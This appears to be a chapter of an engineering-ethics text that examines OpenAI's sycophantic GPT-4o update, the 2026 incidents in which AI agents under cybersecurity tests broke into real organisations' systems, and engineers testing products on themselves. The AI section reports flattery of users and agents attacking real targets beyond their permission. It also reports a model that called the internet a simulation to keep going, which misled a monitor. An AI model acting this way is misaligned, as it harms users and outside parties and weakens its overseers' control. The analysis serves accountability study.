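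### The decision to release

OpenAI put each new version through four main kinds of check.

| Check | What it examined | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff who knew the Model Spec well | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
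| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, as well as answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Small trial with users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the release process. No one had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style.

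The prepared tests may have missed the problem partly because of their format. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead beginners, most research tests for sycophancy use a single question and answer, while real users work through a problem over many turns. Memory makes testing harder still, because a tester with an empty account would not see how stored information about a user affects the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

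The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained this way should do well in such a trial even if its answers haven't improved. At Meta, the model that predicted hearts also predicted which versions of the chatbot would receive more of them, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, nobody at OpenAI was cheating, but the company was still testing for something close to what it had trained the model to produce.

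OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. The company says it launched the update because of the positive signals from users in the trial. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

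OpenAI later said that the launch was "the wrong call" and that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. This went further than Microsoft's apology for Tay, because OpenAI explained what its tests had covered and admitted that its testers had warned it. But it wrote "we" throughout and did not say who made the decision. The testers could report a problem but could not stop the launch, so they were not gatekeepers. Whoever had the power to stop it received their warning and judged it too weak.

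That is different from what happened at Volkswagen, where the managers who overruled their engineers knew what the software did. At OpenAI, even the testers didn't know what was wrong. Whoever approved the launch may deserve some blame for not finding out, but much less than someone who approves a known fraud.

### How much a tester's unease should count

Lambert, an AI researcher, has some sympathy for the decision. OpenAI probably had about a hundred or more signals to look at before the release, and nearly all the measurable ones were good. Models often seem odd, and testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. Researchers and engineers are also used to trusting measurements over gut feelings, usually for good reason.

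Letting any tester's doubts block a release would also block many good updates. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers have doubts about four of those five and about 19 of the 95 good ones. Then 19 of their 23 warnings would be false alarms. If each warning permanently stopped a release, the company would lose almost five good updates for every bad one it prevented. Some of the good updates might have made the model more accurate or safer, so users would lose out too.

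But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to work out what felt wrong, without ignoring the testers or cancelling the update. Engineers could have given the old and new versions the same hundred foolish business plans and counted how many each version praised. This would have been an obvious test, since the staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk. On these invented figures, a company that makes five major updates a year would need such a delay about once a year. A false alarm would have meant only a short delay, whereas the mistake reached a product with 500 million weekly users.

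Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest error was trusting automated tests and user trials over its experts. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company is measuring the wrong thing. "Usually" seems too strong, since testers are probably often uneasy without good reason. Even so, when experienced people dislike a product that scores well, it makes sense to check what the scores measure.

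### Liking an answer is not setting a rule

Users changed GPT-4o's behavior by rating its replies, though nobody had asked them how it should behave in general. A woman who presses thumbs-up after ChatGPT praises her plan to leave her job is rating one reply, and she may be pleased or only polite. She is not asking for a system that praises everyone's plans, and she might object if it encouraged her brother to stop taking his medication. Yet a reward signal turns many such clicks into a general tendency that affects people who never clicked anything.

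The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the update in effect let many small reactions outweigh a rule that OpenAI had written down after some thought. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. A company that wants its users to help set the rules has to ask them about the rules, as the designers of one food-rescue programme did. In the same statement, OpenAI promised to explore "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave by default.

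People can also favour an agreeable chatbot after careful thought. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it had lost the personality they were attached to. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Sam Altman responded by restoring GPT-4o for paying customers. The restored version was not the one from April. In October he said that a new version of ChatGPT would act like a friend only if the user wanted that. The users who complained were asking for a product they knew well, so their requests are much better evidence of what they wanted than a thumbs-up.

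Letting each user choose is sensible for most people, but it works badly for someone who is losing touch with reality, because he may well choose the chatbot that agrees with him. For such cases, someone at the company still has to set a limit that users cannot remove.

### The promised changes

In its May account OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the user trials look good;
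- give more weight to expert testing, and sometimes add an early trial for volunteers who want to give direct feedback;
- improve its prepared tests and user trials, and test for sycophancy before each release;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because it would give the testers' doubts the force they lacked in April. The others would mostly improve the information decision-makers receive.

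Later documents show that OpenAI put some of this into practice. In its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI said it had scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. That October, the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It also let users choose among several personalities, as its first statement had promised.

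These documents are good evidence that OpenAI now measures the problem that embarrassed it, but much weaker evidence about the first promise, since the next fault may be one nobody has thought to measure. To judge that promise, outsiders would need to know how often testers have objected to launches since then and what happened to those launches.

Automated scoring can also bring the problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen. Engineers who replace users' ratings with an AI judge need to check what the judge rewards.

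### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over suicides, delusions and other harm that they link to ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of them, filed seven cases with another firm on November 6, 2025, all concerning GPT-4o. On February 3, 2026, San Francisco Superior Court (2026) approved the coordination of 12 cases from around California. By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

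The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT's design had several defects, including sycophancy, a memory that stored intimate details, and a manner that imitated human empathy. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families have also claimed negligence, which would not depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

In April 2026 a federal judge also refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. The ruling does not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

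In 2026, state governments also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, but also cite sycophancy as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders.

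Lambert thought in 2025 that people were too quick to see malice in a training and testing error. He wrote that those who shape models' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about keeping users hooked. Those people are hardly neutral, but the quick withdrawal of the April update fits his view better than the states' view. The withdrawal is weaker evidence about the rest of GPT-4o's history, which most of the suits concern.

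Learned behaviour also makes the plaintiffs' case harder. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that in a design-defect case the injured person may have to identify a feasible safer design, which is hard when no particular line of code produced the chatbot's words. This should be easier for the April update because OpenAI has named the reward signal it added, and the safer design was the previous version, which it restored in about a day.

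A plaintiff who blames that update would still have to link the harm to the few days it was in use. Adam Raine's parents, who filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, could not do so. According to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), their 16-year-old son died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the release, after months of conversations with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

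## AI agents that entered outside systems during tests in 2026

OpenAI's tests in April 2025 failed to stop a faulty update, but the tests themselves harmed nobody. In 2026 several AI companies found that their tests had reached outside systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

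The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises. Testers give an AI agent a fictional scenario and ask it to break into another machine on a test network and retrieve hidden information, the flag. They want to know before release how much the model could help a criminal, so they switch off the filters that normally block hacking. In all four incidents, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

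### What the models did

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own tests. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by July 24. When Anthropic published its findings on July 30, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

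The earliest of the four incidents was the last to come to light, in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes all four.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
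|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious program in a public software repository, then entered a security firm's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
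| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The repository removed Mythos 5's program within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software in isolation to check it. The damage would probably have been worse if ordinary users had installed the program first.

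The Israeli startup Irregular built all four tests, and other companies also used its test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes a spokesperson who called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". One contractor's mistake therefore affected three competitors. In September Google also confirmed intrusions during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

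### Who got the test wrong

Irregular chose the fictional company's name. The firm says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether such a name belongs to a real company or website, and it blames "human oversight" for missing this one. It adds that the real site was not widely known and that new sites appear all the time. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that these are three different explanations: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. Continual rechecking, one of the firm's proposed remedies, would fully address only the last.

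Irregular's better excuse is that the incidents were hard to spot. They happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the records of any hacking test are full of suspicious activity. The firm usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests.

Anthropic's July review found six runs that had attacked outsiders, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. But an engineer could have found the problem before the first run by checking whether the test machines could reach an outside website, which would have taken minutes.

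Anthropic could also have made that check. It attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and neither company knew about the connection until July. Like the AI engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed, each company may have assumed the check was the other's job.

Anthropic's staff could also have forbidden the models to use the internet, but instead told them they had no access to it. Irregular says the instructions in the test with the shared name gave the addresses where the model should find its target. But according to Anthropic, none of the four sets of instructions limited where the model could search. A human security tester would expect a written list of permitted targets before testing any system.

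Anthropic's managers are responsible for the wider safeguards around the tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), the company admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent months strengthening its own systems against attack but had overlooked tests, especially those run by contractors.

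In July Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good way to organise them, since neither company can then wait for the other. But it does not settle who was to blame, and it should not excuse Irregular, whose business is running such tests safely. Under the Rules that Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf set out, one company's responsibility does not shrink because another shares it.

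### Why Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned

A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its makers did not intend and would not approve of. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had been asked to attack something, and they had good reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September the company changed its mind and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them.

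It found two faults. One was "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Most of the evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

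The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs of a real system made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it acted outside the test network in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only a plain statement that it had reached the public internet kept it from publishing the program by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

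A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model tends to continue what it is doing simply because it has already started.

These methods are limited because other AI models graded most of the results, small changes in a question's wording changed the answers, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Many of Claude's training exercises are simulations, so its guess that it was in another one was not absurd. But the case that Opus 4.7 was reckless does not depend on what it believed, because it identified its target as a real company and attacked it without checking whether it had permission.

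Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also make it harder to blame the misconfiguration for everything. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and listed some systems as off limits. It recorded 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving models from another company. The institute considers its failure to explain how the agents could use the internet a possible cause, but nobody had told them that they had no internet access.

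### Whether the judgement excuses anyone

Irregular is no less responsible for the open connection if the models misbehaved. Testers isolate a model because it may misbehave, and Irregular's customers paid it to find out what dangerous models could do. The open connection also does not excuse the people who trained the model. Anthropic itself said that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail.

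The judgement therefore adds a second group of people who bear some responsibility. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises in which an obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company left these exercises out of the other version because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release.

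Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that removing the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The company found no single root cause for the incident, so the experiment does not prove that the exercises would have prevented it.

This resembles OpenAI's decision in April 2025, when the company gave more weight to clear signs that people liked a model than to faint signs that something was wrong with it. Anthropic's trainers did not know what their choice would lead to, but they knew they were trading some training in when to stop for a more convenient product.

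Another warning sign was that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults, such as tasks that a model could not complete without cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms. Responsibility for these failures is of the ordinary backward-looking kind, and describing their result as "the model was misaligned" does not remove it.

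### A test needs a gatekeeper too

Gatekeepers decide whether to stop a machine mainly by testing it. In these cases the machine reached the public during the test, before the gatekeeper had a result to act on. Someone therefore needs the duty and the power to stop the test itself. The organisations that the models entered had no say in the tests, and knowing that the purpose was safety would not have helped them.

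Giving up such tests would be a poor answer, because a company that never measures what its model can do may release something far more dangerous. Irregular argues that some tests also need real internet access because real attackers use it. That may be true, but connecting a model to the internet with its filters off is closer to a trial on the public than to a laboratory experiment.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and then set rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

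- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each test.
- Testers confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.
- The instructions list what the model may and may not touch, as orders and not as descriptions of the environment.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, ends any run that goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

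The first rule would have prevented the four incidents. The monitor is less certain to work. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, itself an AI model, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for.

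Testing whether a model has improved is also hard. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. A safe test cannot easily show what a model would do if it knew the danger was real, because such a test might have to involve real danger.

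### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office, which has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the request on October 14. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Among other things, the office wanted to know whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

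The EU's formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The companies may be exempt because the Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation. It fits these accidents poorly because Irregular was trying to run a simulation.

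The Commission has a better argument elsewhere in the Act, which requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything a company did before release. Bloomberg's sources likewise suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned researchers not to assume that the exemptions would protect them.

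The lawyers may still win, because the exemption's wording is broad and no court has ruled on how the two provisions interact. If they do, a company would face stricter European rules for selling a model than for testing its most dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. Other laws, including those against computer misuse, would still apply, but The Record reported that it was unclear whether any police force or regulator had opened a case under them.

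### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies also voluntarily gave outsiders access. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for eight weeks, and the two could extend the investigation. METR could see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and question employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. This gave METR a chance to check Anthropic's account of its own failure, which the public could not do with Microsoft's account of Tay.

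On October 15, Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now had access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

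OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a good deal if a report concerned a model about to be released.

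Such access had already exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the monitoring system and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

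Comparing METR's staff to bank examiners overstates their power, because examiners work for an authority that can restrict a bank's business, while METR is a private organisation with no legal power to stop a release or a test. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but it has had to ask for information that METR's staff can look up themselves.

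## Engineers who test a product on themselves

Two engineers at a medical-device start-up spent a month testing its product on their own wrists. The company was designing the device for operating rooms, and the tests squeezed the wrist with more than 200 mmHg of pressure (millimetres of mercury, the unit used for blood pressure). By the end of the month both engineers' wrists ached. One of them, who tells the story anonymously in Gail Baura's *Engineering Ethics* (2006), went to a medical library and learned from three journal articles that the tests had caused carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure harms a nerve in the wrist.

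The engineer warned the head of research that patients might suffer the same injury. The head of research thought this was an exaggeration and suggested that the engineer might have an "unusual" wrist. The engineer kept insisting and eventually got a meeting with an anaesthetist and two surgeons, who confirmed the diagnosis. The surgeons also saw that the steel brace under the device could cause worse harm. It went all the way round the wrist, so during a long operation too little blood might reach the hand, and tissue could die.

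A few days later another anaesthetist, who advised the company and sat on its board, heard about the findings and immediately ordered a new design for the brace. The engineer believed that without him the company would have kept the old one until it severely injured a patient. Only the engineer's side of the story is public, and Baura changed some small details to disguise the company.

The test had a great advantage over a trial on patients, because the engineers could say if a wrist hurt and a patient under general anaesthetic cannot. It also put no outsiders at risk, unlike the hacking tests in which AI agents broke into real companies in 2026. But it did not reveal the greatest danger, which the surgeons worked out from the shape of the brace. The two engineers also needed a director who believed them, because they could not change the product by themselves.

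### Engineering as an experiment on the public

Some of a product's effects appear only when other people use it, however carefully engineers test it. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger therefore described engineering as a form of social experimentation in their 1983 textbook, *Ethics in Engineering*.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, applies the idea to technologies with which people have little practical experience. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, was an experiment in this sense, unlike a bridge of a known design. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what it will do to society, and by the time its effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change it. Because prediction is limited, van de Poel prefers to introduce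 a technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it.

Anyone who calls a launch an experiment takes on the duties of an experimenter. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that an experimenter must watch the results closely to learn anything, and must be able to stop. The public asks for much less from most products. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* (2022), a textbook chapter, compares the launch of the iPhone with that of a new cancer drug. People would have insisted on about ten years of trials for the drug, but nobody expected anything similar of Apple.

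Medical experiments also require consent, and Martin and Schinzinger wanted engineers to obtain it too. Van de Poel sees several difficulties. It may be impossible to find and ask everyone whom an explosion at a chemical plant could harm. Even if everyone could be asked, any one of them could veto the plant, however much the others stood to gain. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of people with similar interests and exposure could consent on behalf of the rest, once the necessary information was widely available. But with a new technology that information may not exist yet, and if the group decides by majority, the members who lose the vote have not consented.

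Van de Poel replaces individual consent with 16 conditions that he derives from medical ethics. Whoever introduces the technology should, among other things:

- first use other reasonable ways of learning about its risks;
- contain the harm, start small and be willing to stop;
- inform the people involved, and let them influence the experiment and withdraw from it;
- get approval from a democratically legitimate body;
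- protect vulnerable people, and compensate anyone who suffers harm that cannot be reversed.

None of the 16 conditions requires engineers to test a product on themselves before others use it. Self-testing is one way to meet the first condition, though, because engineers can learn something from it before they expose anyone else to the product.

### What the Nuremberg Code allows

*The Nuremberg Code*, the best-known set of rules for experiments on people, mentions experimenters who take part. American judges at Nuremberg set out its ten principles in 1947, in the judgment that convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The first principle requires consent and gives each experimenter a personal duty to check that it is genuine. The fifth forbids experiments that are likely to kill or disable people "except, perhaps," those in which the experimenting physicians are subjects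 too. The tenth requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to stop at any stage if continuing is likely to injure someone.

Read literally, the Nuremberg Code's exception for self-experiments lets a researcher risk other people's lives if he also risks his own. Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, traces it to a problem the prosecutors faced. They expected the defendants to point out that the US Army's yellow fever experiments of 1900 and 1901 had also knowingly put lives at risk. The exception would set the American case apart because members of that research team, though not their leader, Walter Reed, had served as subjects.

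Annas thinks the judges should have left out the exception and treated Reed's experiments as unethical. That seems right, because a volunteer who dies is no better off if the researcher also risked death.

### Reasons to go first

The simplest argument for self-testing is fairness. Engineers and their employers expect to gain from a new product, so they should not leave all the early risk to others. Quoted on driverless cars in TechRadar's *Automated cars and AI*, the philosopher Patrick Lin suggests that whoever introduces a risk to society should bear the brunt of it. The physician George Pickering had a similar rule for medicine. He wrote that an experiment is probably justifiable if the experimenter is prepared to undergo the procedure and does so, but that it should not go ahead if he is not prepared to (quoted in Dagi's 1995 encyclopedia entry *Autoexperimentation*, later revised by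 John K. Davis).

Pickering's rule works better as a warning than as permission. If a car company's engineers refuse to ride in its driverless cars, the public should want to know why. But some refusals are reasonable. A healthy engineer has nothing to gain from getting a pacemaker, so it would be more useful to ask whether she would accept one if she had the patient's heart condition.

People who will wear a brace themselves also have a strong motive to check its pressure beforehand. At the start-up, however, this motive affected only those who felt the pain. The head of research, whose own wrist presumably didn't hurt, was much harder to persuade. He might have believed his engineer sooner if he had worn the device for a week, so it makes sense for the people who approve a product to help test it.

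Self-testing can also produce knowledge that is hard to get otherwise. Dagi counts more than 135 recorded self-experiments over four centuries and thinks some were critical, for example in the study of decompression sickness. In 1962 Victor Herbert lived for 18 weeks on a diet almost free of folic acid to test whether a lack of it caused a form of anaemia. The food was so unpleasant that he thought the experiment would probably have failed with another subject. Engineers have a similar advantage in tedious tests, because they know what to look for and why they should keep going.

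### How testers differ from users

Engineers know how their product is supposed to work, and may avoid the wrong button without noticing. They are also mostly healthy adults of working age, so the engineers of a learning thermostat could sleep in cold bedrooms for a year without finding out how the cold would affect somebody's frail parent.

Engineers who test a product on themselves may also accept more risk than other people. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* requires staff to get a review board's approval before they experiment on themselves, partly because enthusiasm for new knowledge may keep them from noticing the danger. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu write in *Is it ever OK for scientists to experiment on themselves?* that at least eight early self-experimenters died from their research. Dagi worries that people who are reckless about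 their own safety become reckless in the rest of their work. This is plausible, but Dagi's entry gives no evidence for it.

Testing in a team can put pressure on engineers to take part. A junior engineer who sees every colleague strap on the device can refuse in theory, but she may reasonably fear that refusing would hurt her reputation. Dagi quotes a policy under which Massachusetts General Hospital usually rejected studies on volunteers from the researcher's own department, because subtle pressure may exist in "even the most harmonious situations". Fisher and Lightner (2009) argue that graduate engineers have a right to know about the wider social aspects of the research they take part in.

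The start-up's engineer didn't know even the basic medical facts, and later wrote that knowing them would have led to far fewer tests. So engineers can test their own product on themselves without giving informed consent. Talking to a hand surgeon first would probably have spared both of them the injury.

### Fifty testers and a rare fault

Suppose that a fault affects 1 user in 1,000 and that a team of 50 tries the product. Each tester has a 0.999 chance of escaping the fault, so the chance that at least one of them meets it is

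1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. Nineteen times out of 20 such a team will find nothing. If the company then sells the product to 100,000 people, about 100 of them will meet the fault.

The calculation also works in the other direction. If none of the 50 testers has any trouble, the fault may still be fairly common. To find out how common, look for the rate *p* at which a team of 50 would escape it only one time in 20:

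(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.058.

A clean test therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than about 6% of users. Statisticians estimate this threshold by dividing 3 by the number of testers, which works well for all but very small teams.

| Testers | Chance of meeting a fault that affects 1 user in 1,000 | Highest fault rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence |
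|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 50 | 5% | 6% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

In the late 1970s Beppino Giovanella swallowed huge doses of thymidine, a possible cancer drug, after the US Food and Drug Administration refused to allow trials because nobody had shown that it was safe. Dagi's entry credits him with proving its safety but, as the table's first row shows, his survival ruled out only the possibility that the drug harmed nearly everyone who took it.

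A bad result is much more informative than a good one. Barry Marshall, who later won a Nobel Prize, swallowed bacteria to show their part in causing gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach. One case can show that something happens, but not how often. At the start-up, both testers' wrists ached. If only 1 person in 100 had a wrist "unusual" enough to react, the chance that two engineers both had one would be 1 in 10,000, so the head of research's explanation, that their wrists were unusual, was a poor one.

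Even a bad result can mislead people about its cause. In 1770 the surgeon John Hunter, who believed that gonorrhoea and syphilis were the same disease, infected himself with discharge from a man with gonorrhoea. He developed signs of syphilis and concluded that he had been right, but the man with gonorrhoea most probably had syphilis too.

Longer tests make it easier to catch faults that occur at random. If 50 people use a product for 30 days, they produce 1,500 days of use, which gives them about a 78% chance of seeing a fault that strikes on one day in 1,000. But if a fault depends on the shape of a user's wrist, another month with the same testers may reveal nothing new. All these calculations also hold only if the testers resemble the users. If a fault affects only people over 75, a working-age team of any size will miss it.

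For an adaptive system, even the 6% limit holds only for the version the team tested. Suppose 50 employees of a lift company ride in its learning lift for a month without trouble. During that month, the lift learns from lift engineers. After a year in a hospital it will follow different rules, and the test provides little evidence about how those will work. A maker who updates a fixed product has a similar problem, but knows when the product has changed and can test it again.

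### Whether self-testing is necessary or sufficient

Annas argues that self-testing is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify exposing other people, and *Self-Experimentation* reaches the same conclusion. It is not sufficient because a small group of testers tends to miss rare faults, and their willingness to take a risk doesn't show that anyone else is willing.

Engineers also don't need to test a product on themselves if there is a better way to decide, such as ethics board review and participants' informed consent, according to *Self-Experimentation*. They cannot test some products on themselves, such as an incubator for premature babies, but nobody thinks this makes the incubator unethical.

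This argument relies on independent review and consent, which medicine has and much of engineering lacks. Where both are missing, self-testing may be one of the few checks left. It is still not strictly necessary, since the company could set up its own review instead. But a company with neither self-testing nor review has a much weaker defence than a hospital that relies on its ethics board.

Annas also calls an experiment that a researcher performs only on himself "self indulgence" rather than research. That seems too harsh a judgment of the two engineers, who learned something important about a device that other people were about to wear. Dagi opposes most self-experiments but accepts that they may be useful in pilot studies that test whether a procedure is feasible or a drug is safe in healthy people. He also makes an exception for scientists who let other investigators supervise them,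 and a supervising doctor might have stopped the wrist tests in the first week.

### Employees in driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars often let their employees ride first. Waymo began giving employees driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, before offering them to the public. Employees can find out whether the car brakes too hard, stops in awkward places or frightens its passengers.

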